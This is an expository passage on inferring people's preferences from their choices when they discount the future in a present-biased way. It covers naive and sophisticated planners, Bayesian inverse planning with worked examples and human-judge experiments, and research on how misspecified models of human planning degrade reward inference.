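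In week 1, the naive person compares a cost of 3 now with a cost of 5 next week, which she halves to 2.5, so she puts the report off. She does the same in week 2 (5 against 4) and week 3 (8 against 6.5), and misses the Depp film. The sophisticated person knows that she would delay in week 3, so waiting in week 2 would mean missing the Depp film, which she would count in week 2 as a cost of 6.5. She would therefore write the report in week 2, at a cost of 5. Because she knows this in week 1, she can safely put the report off then, and she delays by one week instead of three.

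With immediate costs, a sophisticated person always does at least as well as a naive one by the long-run standard, and a slight bias can seriously harm only the naive person. The naive person makes the same small mistake repeatedly, each time believing it is the last. The sophisticated person knows when she will do the task if she doesn't do it now, so she decides to delay only once.

A sophisticated person may even act sooner than someone with no present bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday. The televised sports she would miss by writing are worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. A time-consistent person writes on Saturday. The sophisticated person predicts that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes a worse paper on Friday. A learner who expected present bias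 to cause delay would instead see her act early.

In all these examples the sophisticated person acts no later than the naive one, and O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that this holds for any activity done exactly once. It need not hold for an activity done twice. Suppose films worth 6, 11 and 21 are on in successive weeks, with $\beta = 1/2$. With one coupon, the sophisticated person goes in week 1 and the naive person in week 2. With two coupons that must both be used, the naive person goes in weeks 1 and 2, and the sophisticated person in weeks 2 and 3. Skipping the first film is a kind of commitment, because it ensures that she will still have a coupon for the last one.

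Predictions about sophisticated people can also depend on details that a learner may not know, such as the exact number of days available for a task. In the last section's example, the cost of sending a parcel grows by half every day. If there is also a final day on which she has to send it, the sophisticated person sends it on the first day when the number of days is odd and on the second when it is even (Sarver 2024, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*). Sarver calls this pattern a bit strange and potentially unrealistic, and notes that later work with uncertain costs gets more intuitive results.

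### Being partly right about oneself

To predict what a partially naive person will do, the learner needs $\beta$, $\delta$ and $\hat\beta$, the present bias she expects to have later. This expected bias equals $\beta$ for a sophisticated person and 1 for a naive one, and lies in between for a partially naive person. Her forecasts of her own behaviour are evidence about $\hat\beta$, while the choices she makes in the moment are evidence about $\beta$.

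The learner predicts a person's actions in two passes. It first runs backward induction for an imaginary sophisticated person whose bias is $\hat\beta$, which shows what the real person expects to do at each date. It then finds her best action at each date, using her real $\beta$ and those mistaken expectations.

Sarver shows that in the report example, where $\beta$ is 1/2, raising $\hat\beta$ first makes her write the report earlier and then much later, rather than moving her gradually from the sophisticated pattern to the naive one. For any $\hat\beta$ below 8/13, or about 0.615, she writes it in week 2, as a sophisticated person would. From there up to 0.625 she writes it in week 1, because she wrongly thinks that if she waited she would do it in week 3, and that prospect is bad enough to make her start now. From 0.625 upwards she expects each week to do it the following week and leaves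 it until week 4, as a fully naive person does, even when $\hat\beta$ is close to 0.625 and she correctly foresees most of her bias.

Sarver also proves that in any given problem, a person whose $\hat\beta$ is close enough to $\beta$ behaves like a sophisticated one. But how close it has to be depends on the problem, and any error, however small, does great harm in some problem. Suppose a person's $\beta$ is 0.5, her $\hat\beta$ is 0.52, and the cost of a task grows by 95 percent each day. Tomorrow's cost looks slightly smaller to her than today's (0.5 × 1.95 = 0.975), so she waits. She expects to do the task tomorrow, because she believes her bias will be 0.52, which would make the following day's cost look slightly larger than tomorrow's (0.52 × 1.95 = 1.014). After ten such days, a task that would have cost 1 costs about 795.

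### When ties change the prediction

Skalse and Abate prove that every problem that must end within a fixed number of steps has at least one sophisticated policy that involves no randomness. Naive and resolute policies also exist in these problems. Skalse and Abate require the problem to end because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so a steady reward that never stopped would have infinite value. A problem may have several sophisticated policies, though, and they can differ in value.

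Ties can lead to more than one sophisticated policy. If the last film in the coupon example is worth 16 instead of 13, the person is indifferent in week 3, since the great film is worth 8 and the last film counts as 8. In week 2 she is not indifferent, because she values the great film at 4 and the last film at 8, while the good film is worth 5. If she expects to go in week 3, she would rather go in week 2, and by the same reasoning as before she ends up going in week 1. If she expects to wait in week 3, she waits all along and sees the last film. Both policies are sophisticated, because every choice fits her preferences at the time, but in week 1 she values the first policy at 3 and the second at 8. An exponential discounter never has this problem, because if two options are tied for her later self, they are tied for her earlier self too.

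The average of the two policies isn't sophisticated. It gives her an even chance of going in each of the first three weeks. With an even chance of going in week 3, waiting in week 2 is worth 6 to her, so she would wait rather than see the good film, which is worth 5. Skalse and Abate prove that such averages can fail to be sophisticated, so the sophisticated policies can't be described as all the ways of choosing the best actions from one fixed table of values.

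They resolve this by choosing the policy that gives all tied actions equal probability in every state. They prove that it always exists and is unique in problems that must end. In the example, she goes in week 3 or week 4 with equal probability. O'Donoghue and Rabin instead assume that people act when indifferent, which also gives a unique answer, but here it predicts that she sees the mediocre film in week 1. Neither convention has much psychological basis. Exact ties are rare, but the prediction still jumps near them. If the last film is worth 15.9, the sophisticated person goes in week 1, and if it is worth 16.1, she waits until week 4. So when a learner compares candidate rewards, a tiny change in one of them may reverse the prediction. The noisy recursion of Evans and colleagues smooths out this jump, because a small change in value changes the probabilities only slightly.

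### Why the usual shortcut fails

Ordinary planning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \big( r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big).$$

The equation works because viewing the future from one step earlier multiplies the value of everything in it by $\gamma$, which doesn't change the ranking of plans. One number per state is therefore enough both to choose actions in that state and to evaluate it from earlier states.

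In the gym example, one value per state is not enough. Exercising is worth −1 to a person at the gym and 2 to the same person one step earlier, and no discount factor turns −1 into 2. Skalse and Abate point out that for non-exponential discounting, the values of naive and sophisticated people do not in general satisfy a local equation of this sort. The learner has to keep a separate value for each state at each delay, as Evans and colleagues' recursion does.

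Quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs less bookkeeping, because $\beta$ reduces all later rewards alike. For a sophisticated person with policy $\pi$, it is enough to track the long-run value $W$ of what she will really do:

$$W(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')], \qquad \pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \big( r(s,a) + \beta\delta\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')] \big).$$

She includes $\beta$ when she chooses, but her earlier selves leave it out when they evaluate the result. If $\beta$ is 1, the two parts combine into the Bellman equation.

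### Larger and endless problems

Backward induction needs a last step to start from. When there is none, economists treat the person as a series of selves playing a game, and look for a rule that no self wants to break as long as the others follow it. If the rule depends only on the current state, they call it a Markov perfect equilibrium. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Harris and Laibson proved that an equilibrium exists for quasi-hyperbolic consumers, but Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria in a standard model of economic growth. In such a case, a learner that knew a sophisticated person's rewards and discounting exactly still could not predict what she would do.

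Cao and Wang (2026) note in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* that there may also be no equilibrium without randomness, even with finitely many states. They therefore add a small bonus for unpredictability, which makes each self choose by much the same exponential rule as a noisily rational person. They prove that equilibria then exist under fairly broad conditions, and that some sequence of them approaches an equilibrium of the original problem as the bonus shrinks to zero.

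Finding an equilibrium is a separate difficulty. The natural method is policy iteration, which starts with a guess about how the later selves will behave, computes the best response, uses that as the next guess and repeats. Cao and Wang prove that it converges quickly when the person discounts the future steeply enough, but they also give a two-state example in which it never converges. The person incurs a penalty of 2 for each period in the bad state, and a further 4 when she leaves it for good. Her discount weights are almost exactly those of a quasi-hyperbolic person with $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.99$. She prefers to stay for now if she expects to leave next period, but to leave at once if she expects never to leave. Policy iteration therefore alternates between staying and leaving forever, even though the problem with the bonus has a single equilibrium, in which she leaves with a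 probability of slightly under one half each period.

Other recent work uses model-free algorithms, which learn from sampled experience without being given the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Eshwar, Roy and Thoppe propose what they describe as the first such algorithm for finding a Markov perfect equilibrium, and test it on a stock-keeping problem with random demand. They offer evidence that the algorithm converges to sets of values that its idealised dynamics can remain in, and prove that every equilibrium is such a set. These results do not rule out the algorithm settling somewhere that is not an equilibrium.

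The resolute person's behavior is much easier to compute. Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, proves that with quasi-hyperbolic discounting her best plan is to choose the first step using $\beta$ and then follow the ordinary policy of an exponential discounter. The paper also gives a model-free algorithm that provably converges to the values this plan requires. Eshwar doesn't develop the algorithm for the naive person, but it should work for her too, because she makes the resolute person's plan afresh at every date and carries out only its first step.

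## Inferring preferences and planning style together

Bayesian inverse planning infers a person's preferences, beliefs and planning style together from what they did. The learner lists possible combinations of the three and calculates how likely someone with each combination would have been to act as the person did. It then gives more weight to the combinations that make those actions more likely.

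Evans and colleagues describe a candidate by five things: her utilities (their word for rewards), her beliefs about the world, her discount rate $k$, her noise level $\alpha$, and her type, which is time-consistent, naive or sophisticated. If $\theta$ is a candidate and $a_{0:T}$ are the observed actions, then

$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The prior, $P(\theta)$, is the weight the learner gives the candidate before seeing any actions. The likelihood, $P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)$, is the probability that this candidate would take all the observed actions. The learner computes it by multiplying the probabilities of the separate choices, which come from the planning recursion in the last section. It then multiplies prior by likelihood for every candidate and divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the new weights, called the posterior, add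 up to 1.

Suppose a learner sees someone buy the gym membership and then go home. It considers only four candidates, each equally likely at first. For all four, buying costs 1, exercising costs 16 and $\alpha$ is 1. The present-biased candidates have $k = 1$, and the time-consistent ones do not discount.

| Candidate | Chance of buying | Chance of then going home | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
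| Naive, benefit of 30 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Sophisticated, benefit of 30 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Time-consistent, benefit of 30 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00 |
| Time-consistent, benefit of 10 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The learner ends up assigning a 75 percent probability to exercise having a benefit of 30 for her, although she skipped it. With only the two time-consistent candidates, it would have put almost all its probability on a benefit of 10, which is less than the effort. But two actions are not much evidence. If the learner had started with 70 percent on the last candidate and 10 percent on each of the others, it would still have finished with about 70 percent on the last one.

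Evans and colleagues use uniform priors, so they treat every value within set limits as equally likely before seeing the person's choices. They divide each continuous quantity into a grid of values and enumerate all the combinations. They write the person's planning as a short program, and their programming language, WebPPL, automatically infers preferences and planning style from the person's choices. This makes it easy to add further biases.

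### Two walks to lunch

The main example is a map of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. One branch is slightly nearer the starting point, and the other is beside the shortest route to the café. We assume for now that the walker knows the area and that the two branches are identical.

Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café but turns off to eat at the second donut shop. This is a bad route whatever she wanted, since someone who wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer branch. The model infers that either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and gave in to a temptation she had not foreseen.

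If she is naive, her walk puts a lower and an upper bound on the café's utility. Suppose, for illustration, that the nearer donut shop is 3 steps from the start and the café is 6, and that where she turns aside, the second donut shop is 1 step away and the café is 3. Let donuts be worth $D$ and the café $V$ on arrival, with a reward $t$ steps away discounted by $1/(1+t)$. At the start she prefers the café to the nearer donut shop, so $V/7$ is more than $D/4$, and $V$ is above $1.75D$. At the turn she prefers the second donut shop to the café, so $D/2$ is more than $V/4$, and $V$ is below $2D$.

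Beth also wants to eat at the café, but she takes a longer route that avoids the second donut shop, and she gets there. A naive walker with her tastes would take the short route because she would expect to resist the donuts, and a time-consistent walker who preferred the café would take it because she really would resist them. So if Beth knows the area and doesn't simply enjoy walking, the best explanation for her detour is that she expects to give in on the short route. The detour is therefore evidence about her tastes as well as her planning, because it suggests that she prefers the café from a distance, but not by enough to resist the donuts when she is near them.

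Evans and colleagues say that without the longer route, Beth would go straight to the nearer donut shop, unless she valued the café so highly that she could correctly predict she would resist the donuts. A learner who saw only that trip would have little reason to suspect that she preferred the café.

### Why each restaurant has two utilities

The simple numbers used for Alice can't explain Beth. Suppose her detour takes 8 steps. She prefers it to the nearer donut shop only if $V/9$ is more than $D/4$, which means $V$ must be more than $2.25D$. But if $V$ is more than $2D$, she would resist the donuts on the short route and not need a detour, so no value of $V$ makes her take the detour at these distances.

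The model of Evans and colleagues gives every restaurant an immediate utility, received on arrival, and a delayed utility, received one step later. This can make food especially tempting when it is close. If donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −9 one step later, their discounted value is $10/4 - 9/5 = 0.7$ from three steps away and $10/2 - 9/3 = 2$ from one step away. This value nearly triples over those two steps, whereas the discounted value of the single utility $D$ only doubled.

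If all of the café's utility comes on arrival, Beth now takes the detour whenever $V$ is between 6.3 and 8. The range for Alice's walk also widens, to between 4.9 and 8. The separate utilities also let the learner represent donuts as something a person will choose at the counter and regret afterwards.

Beth's range depends on how steeply she discounts. With the same distances and the same donuts:

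| Discount rate $k$ | Café utilities that produce the detour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 to 5.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 to 8.0 |
| 2 | 7.3 to 10.7 |

Evans and colleagues find the same pattern in their posterior for Beth's walk. The walk is explained best when the café's utility and the discount rate $k$ are in balance. For a given $k$, if the utility is very high, she can safely take the short route, and if it is low, she goes to the donut shop. The learner can't tell from this one walk whether Beth likes the café a lot and discounts steeply, or likes it less and discounts less steeply.

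### A closed noodle shop

The detour has a different explanation if the learner does not know what Beth knows. Suppose the noodle shop on her longer route is closed today, and she may not know that. Someone who wanted noodles would walk there, find the shop closed and carry on to the café. That person would take the same route as Beth without being present-biased, and the café would be their second choice.

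Evans and colleagues allow for this possibility by giving each candidate a probability that the shop is open, which she updates by Bayes' rule from what she sees on the way. The learner has to infer this belief together with her tastes. Suppose a time-consistent walker dislikes every step by 0.1, the noodle shop is 5 steps away, and the café is 6 steps away directly or 8 by way of the noodle shop. If she thinks the shop is open with probability $p$, she sets out for it when she prefers noodles to the café by more than $0.2/p - 0.3$. At $p = 0.9$ she goes even if she likes the two equally. At $p = 0.1$ her preference for noodles has to exceed 1.7, and at $p = 0.01$ it has to be almost 20.

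The published posterior has a similar shape. If the walker strongly believes that the shop is open, her route is most plausible when she also likes noodles a lot. If she believes that it is closed, her taste for noodles doesn't affect her route, so the learner finds out nothing about that taste.

Alice may also have taken this walk because she didn't know that the nearer donut shop was open, or because she likes the donuts at the second one better. In both cases she wanted donuts from the beginning. A helpful assistant would tell her about the nearer shop in the first case and leave her alone in the second. If she was instead naive, the assistant might do better to suggest a route without donuts.

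Observing repeated choices helps to distinguish false beliefs from temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2016), in the interactive online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, discuss a smoker called Fred, who has tried to quit several times and knows both the health effects and, from experience, what the cravings are like. They argue that a change of belief requires an observation, and a craving changes what Fred wants without being evidence about the world. This counts against the claim that he briefly believes smoking is good for him each time he lights up. By the same reasoning, a walker who took a detour for noodles should stop taking it once she learns that the shop is shut for good, but a walker who takes it to avoid donuts has reason to continue.

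People also forget things, and a learner can treat a poor memory as another unknown. In *More than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) use a person's movements in a navigation task to infer how quickly her memory decays. In simulations, their method accurately recovers the memory limit from fewer than 100 steps. This is good evidence that the inference works when the model of forgetting is right, but simulations can't show whether real people forget that way.

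### Donuts twice, the café once

Evans and colleagues also apply their model to the diner mentioned earlier. Over three lunches, she eats donuts twice and reaches the café once, taking the same detour as Beth. The model gives a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that she prefers the café.

Her detour suggests that she prefers the café, even though a count of her choices would point to donuts. The donut visits are only weak evidence against the café, because a present-biased person who prefers it will still often end up with donuts. The detour is harder to explain if she prefers donuts.

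Still, 0.59 is close to even odds. The learner's prior allows for people whose choices are very noisy, and they could take a single detour by accident. As Evans and colleagues make high noise less likely in the prior, the probability that she prefers the café rises.

### Comparing the model with human judges

These inferences seem reasonable, but they can't be checked against the walkers' real preferences because the walkers are invented. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model's inferences with those of people who saw the same walks. They assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

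In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations of either Alice's walk or Beth's on a scale from 1 to 3. These judges knew that the walker had an accurate picture of the area, and they had already seen two of her earlier lunch choices, which suggested that she preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. The other explanations were that the walker wanted variety, or simply liked long walks or donuts. All the explanations came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own, so Evans and colleagues did not introduce the idea of temptation themselves. But the set-up favoured temptation, because it ruled out false beliefs and made it likely that the walker liked the café.

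Unlike in the first experiment, the judges in the second saw no earlier lunches and were not told that the walker knew the area. The noodle shop was closed for Beth's walk. This time 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. False beliefs and plain preferences, such as liking the second donut shop better, now scored higher than time inconsistency, both with the judges and in the model.

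The model scores an explanation by averaging the probability of the walk over all the candidates that the explanation covers. Naivety scores low because it produces Alice's walk only for a narrow range of utilities. In the worked example the range was 4.9 to 8, so if the prior spreads the café's utility evenly between 0 and 20, only about 15 percent of naive candidates would make the walk even without noise. For each walk, the same three of the four properties scored highest in the model and among the judges. This is a fairly weak test, because two random selections of three from four would match a quarter of the time.

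In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged which restaurant the walker preferred. Evans and colleagues compare the 54 percent who chose the café with the model's 0.59. They report a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points, or 47 to 61 percent, which includes 50 percent. The interval looks too narrow, because if each person gave one answer, 7 points is about one standard error, and the usual 95 percent interval would run from roughly 40 to 68 percent.

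So the experiment does not establish that most people would infer a preference for the café. It is better evidence against the view that people take someone's most frequent choice to be her favourite, because then nearly all the judges should have said donuts. The 54 percent is a share of people and the 0.59 is a degree of confidence, so their closeness means less than it seems to. If every judge had been 59 percent confident in the café, all 50 would presumably have picked it.

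Agreement with human judges supports the claim that the model reasons about temptation and ignorance roughly as people do. It doesn't show that the reasoning is correct, because the model and people could make the same mistake about why someone takes a detour. A stronger test would use real diners whose preferences researchers could establish independently. Evans and colleagues also call for standards other than human judgment.

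### Work left to the last day

The online textbook applies joint inference to a more common kind of behaviour. In its example, a person has a task to finish before a deadline. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1 and earns a reward the next day, or wait, which reduces that reward by 0.1. Over the ten days of the problem, she waits for the first eight and works on the ninth, her last chance.

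Two learners observe her day by day. Both consider rewards of 0.5 and every whole number from 2 to 8, and noise levels from almost random to almost perfect. One learner assumes that she is time-consistent. The other also allows for naive hyperbolic discounting, with $k$ equal to 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, where $k = 0$ means no discounting.

After she has waited eight days, the learner that assumes time consistency assigns a probability of almost 1 to the reward not being worth the work. It gives a probability of 0.005 that she will do the task at the last minute, while the other learner gives about 0.2.

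Most of this difference remains if we ignore noise and count candidates. Of the 40 combinations of reward and $k$, 16 would wait for all eight days. Twelve of these never do the work, because the reward is too small or the discounting too steep even on the last day. The other four do it at the last minute. One has $k = 2$ and a reward of 4, and three have $k = 4$ and rewards of 6, 7 and 8. These four are 25 percent of the 16, close to the textbook's figure. Among the candidates who do not discount, only the one with a reward of 0.5 waits, and she never works.

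When the person then does the task, the learner that assumes time consistency has to reverse its earlier conclusion and infer that the reward is much larger than the cost. It also infers that her choices are extremely noisy, since she missed a good option day after day. The learner that allows for discounting raises its estimate of the reward but hardly changes its estimate of her noise. In the count without noise, the average reward rises from about 3 over the 16 candidates who wait to 6.25 over the four who finish. Both learners now infer that she values the result, but only the one that allows for discounting provides a reason to expect her to be late again.

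Allowing for present bias does not always make such a large difference. In an earlier example, Evans and colleagues imagine someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper but never does. The promise makes her slightly worse off each day until she does the work, so a time-consistent person whose choices had no randomness would either promise and help promptly or not promise at all. Both learners infer that she puts a low value on helping, but the learner that allows for discounting infers a somewhat higher value, because steep discounting can account for some of her inaction.

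Doing a task late is not always a sign of present bias either. In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) suggest that both good and bad decisions can lead people to delay. A time-consistent person might leave a task until last because she has something better to do this week. The textbook's learners cannot infer this, because they are built on the assumption that waiting always leaves her worse off.

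### Looking only a few steps ahead

Planning style includes more than how people discount. In another of the textbook's examples, a person repeatedly chooses between an option that always gives chocolate and an unknown one. She thinks the unknown option has a 30 percent chance of always giving champagne, worth 20 to her, and otherwise gives nothing. She picks the chocolate, perhaps because she likes it very much, or perhaps because she plans as if only the next few choices counted and so sees little point in trying the other option.

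If she plans perfectly and has two choices to make, picking chocolate first means it is worth at least 9.2 to her. With ten choices, it must be worth at least 16.2, because a good discovery would benefit her over more choices. If she considers only the next choice, chocolate need only be worth 6, however many choices remain. A learner that assumes perfect planning therefore infers a stronger preference for chocolate when the series is longer. A learner that allows for short-sightedness can explain the same choice by inferring that she doesn't look far ahead.

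## What a wrong model of the person costs

The learners in the last section had the right model of the person among their candidates, but a real learner often won't. It can assume a particular bias, at the risk of being wrong, try to learn from data how the person plans, or assume noisy rationality and treat every lapse as a random error. Nearly all the evidence on which works best comes from simulated people, because researchers know their rewards and can check the learner's answer. With real people, researchers would first have to infer the rewards themselves.

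### Worse than not looking

The usual score in these tests is the log loss, $-\ln P(\theta^*)$, where $P(\theta^*)$ is the probability that the learner gives to the true rewards. Lower is better. For the naive gym member from the last section, a learner that considers only the two time-consistent candidates starts with even odds, which is a log loss of 0.69. After watching her buy a membership and go home, it gives the true benefit of 30 a probability of about three in a million, and its log loss rises to 12.7.

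Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that this can happen with many kinds of bias. They start from the Bellman equation and change one part of it at a time. Replacing the maximum with a weighted average gives a noisily rational person. Distorting the transition probabilities gives an optimist, or someone who overestimates her control over events. Transforming the rewards gives someone who minds losses more than she enjoys gains. To make the person short-sighted, they lower $\gamma$ or let her look only a few steps ahead.

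They then simulated these people in small random worlds with ten states and 64 possible reward functions, and computed the learner's posterior exactly. One learner knew the person's bias, while the other assumed noisy rationality with a fixed noise level. Assuming the wrong model worsened inference far more than any difference between the biases did, and the learner that assumed noisy rationality could end up with a worse log loss than its prior. In one example, a person on a grid looks at most four steps ahead. She walks to a reward at the bottom because she can't see the one at the top, and a learner that assumes she is noisily rational infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one.

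Fixing the noise level probably exaggerates the damage. In the gym example, $\alpha$ was 1. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, the learner would still give the true benefit a probability of about 35 percent, which is below even odds but not disastrous. A learner that can raise its noise estimate when the person does something surprising is partly protected, although it then learns little from her.

A learner with a roughly correct model of the person's bias usually still beat the learner that assumed noisy rationality. This held when the model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also held when the model assumed a low $\gamma$ but the person ignored everything beyond a few steps, or the reverse.

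It is less clear how much these results tell us about present bias. Chan and colleagues do include a hyperbolic person, with the update

$$V(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r + V(s')}{1 + kV(s')}\right].$$

Under this rule, a single reward $R$ at delay $t$ is worth $R/(1+ktR)$, so the person discounts hyperbolically. But the reciprocal of that value is $1/R + kt$, so delaying two rewards equally adds the same amount to both reciprocals, and she never reverses her preference between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. The person who looks only a few steps ahead does change her plans, but in the opposite direction from a present-biased person, because she ignores a large, distant reward until it is within those few steps. So the simulations show that a wrong model can make the inferred preferences much less accurate, but they don't test the naive or sophisticated people of the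 earlier sections.

### How a bias can help the learner

In the random worlds, a learner with the correct model could do better with a biased person than with a rational one. This happened at some strength of every type of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses. Chan and colleagues had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

They found the same in a driving simulation. A driver has to merge between two other cars and has one of four possible reward functions, which differ in how much she values speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whichever reward function she has. One who plans three or five steps ahead merges if she cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if she cares a lot. The last column of the table converts the log loss into the number of equally likely reward functions that would produce it.

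| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent number of candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 4.0 |

The learner starts with four candidates. It learns almost nothing from the farsighted driver, but it learns enough from the most short-sighted driver to halve the number of candidates.

Behaviour is informative when it varies with the rewards, and the best behaviour often doesn't. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems rational behaviour says nothing about the rewards while noisily rational behaviour identifies them completely. If someone always picks the better of two options, the learner finds out which one she prefers but not by how much. If she picks it 73 percent of the time and the learner knows that $\alpha$ is 1, the difference in value must be 1. (The learner has to know her choice probabilities exactly for this, so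 it needs a great deal of data.)

Present bias can help in the same way. A time-consistent walker who prefers the café to the donuts takes the short route whether her preference is slight or strong. A learner could infer from Beth's detour that the café's utility was between 6.3 and 8, but only if it knew her discount rate. Chan and colleagues likewise say that a learner needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would at least let the learner know which bias to expect.

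### Learning how the person plans

One way to avoid assuming the wrong bias is to learn from data how the person gets from rewards to actions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They still needed some assumptions, because if the person might plan in any way at all, then any rewards fit her behaviour (see the next section). They assumed that she plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version of the method, they also gave the learner her rewards in some of the tasks. In the other, they gave it none of her rewards but assumed that she plans fairly well.

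Shah and colleagues model the person as a neural network built to imitate repeated Bellman updates. It takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the learner first trains the network on those tasks until its policies match the person's. For a new task, it keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rewards until the network produces the behaviour the person showed. If no rewards are known, the learner first trains the network to imitate a simulated rational planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. When Shah and colleagues skipped the training on the simulated planner, the inferred rewards were practically worthless.

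They tested both versions on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares, using 8,000 policies from each of twelve simulated people. The version with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of these policies. The simulated people included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, with and without noise. Each score is the reward an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

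| Simulated person | Network assumes rationality | Network assumes noisy rationality | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, no rewards known | Exact rational planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
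| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

For the noisy naive and sophisticated people, learning the planner with known rewards raises the score by more than 20 points over assuming noisy rationality. Without known rewards, the gain for these two is within the margin of error. The best results in the table therefore depend on watching someone in thousands of tasks where the learner already knows what that person wants, which would be hard to arrange outside a laboratory.

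Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's inexactness lowered scores more than learning the bias raised them. When the simulated person was fully rational, the trained network scored 86.9 percent, 11 points below an exact planner's 98.1. Learning the planner with known rewards had scored 10 points higher on average than assuming noisy rationality. The network makes only ten rounds of updates, which may be too few to carry information about a reward across the whole map.

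The exact planner scored about 96 percent on naive and sophisticated people who made no random errors, even though it wrongly assumed they were rational. But with noisy people it got less than half the available reward, presumably because it treats every random error as deliberate. The comparison also leaves out an exact planner with the person's actual bias, which Evans and colleagues' method provides. And as Shah and colleagues suggest, a learner can score well on these maps just from seeing where the person ends up, even if it misjudges everything she passed on the way.

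Both sets of simulations are several years old, and better networks would improve the learned planners. Much of the later research has gone in a different direction, though. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that keep the noisily rational model but vary the noise level with the kind of feedback, the expertise of the person giving it or the difficulty of the question. The paper's own method uses a language model to estimate how likely a choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and assumes more noise where bias is likely. Suppose three biased choices favour one answer and an unbiased choice favours the other. If the biased choices count with $\alpha = 0.1$ and the unbiased one with $\alpha = 0.9$, the unbiased choice outweighs the other three. In tests where simulated biased choices outnumbered the others by three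 to one, models trained with this adjustment picked the biased answer less often than models trained without it.

Giving biased choices less weight is safer than taking them at face value, but it discards information about the person's preferences. If the donut eater is present-biased, her stop at the donut shop puts an upper limit on how much she likes the café. A learner that only gives the stop less weight never finds that limit.

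### Help that makes things worse

The harm is more serious when the learner acts on its inference. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) describes a dieter whose behaviour is a compromise between an impulsive system 1 and a system 2 that plans. System 1 gets a reward of 1 from a donut and 0 from a kale smoothie. System 2 gets −1 from the donut and 1 from the kale. As with Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, overruling system 1 takes effort, which reduces the value of the chosen option by $\psi$ times the reward that system 1 gives up. If both are in front of her, the donut is worth −1 and the kale $1 - \psi$, so she chooses the kale only if $\psi$ is at most 2.

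In the simulation $\psi$ is 5, so she eats the donut. But system 1 has a discount factor of 0.6 per step and system 2 has one of 0.99, so system 1 has less influence on choices made in advance. When she chooses a snack two steps ahead, she values the kale at $0.99^2 - 5 \times 0.6^2$, or about −0.82, and the donut at −0.98, so she would commit herself to the kale.

Peysakhovich puts her on a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie. From the corner she takes a roundabout path that avoids the donut and reaches the kale. If she starts close to the donut, she eats it. He then gave a standard inverse reinforcement learner 50 walks from every possible starting square, along with the true discount rates. It concluded that she likes donuts, because it had no other way to explain the walks that end at one. An assistant that relied on this inference and had to choose between giving her a donut and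 giving her nothing would give her the donut, at a cost of 1 to system 2. More walks would not correct the mistake. (Calling this harm assumes that system 2's rewards are the ones that count, which is a question for a later section.)

Learners with the correct two-system model recovered the fact that only system 1 likes donuts, but a nearly correct model was not always good enough. In one version of the dieter, system 1 foresees that system 2 will restrain it later, and in the other it doesn't. A learner that wrongly assumed foresight still got the order of her preferences right, but one that wrongly assumed no foresight made the same mistake as the standard learner. This is less encouraging than Chan and colleagues' result with approximate models, and it is hard to tell in advance which case a learner is in.

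Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply a similar idea to online platforms. They compare a platform to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The platform in their model is run only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because its operators see what users do and take longer visits to mean happier users.

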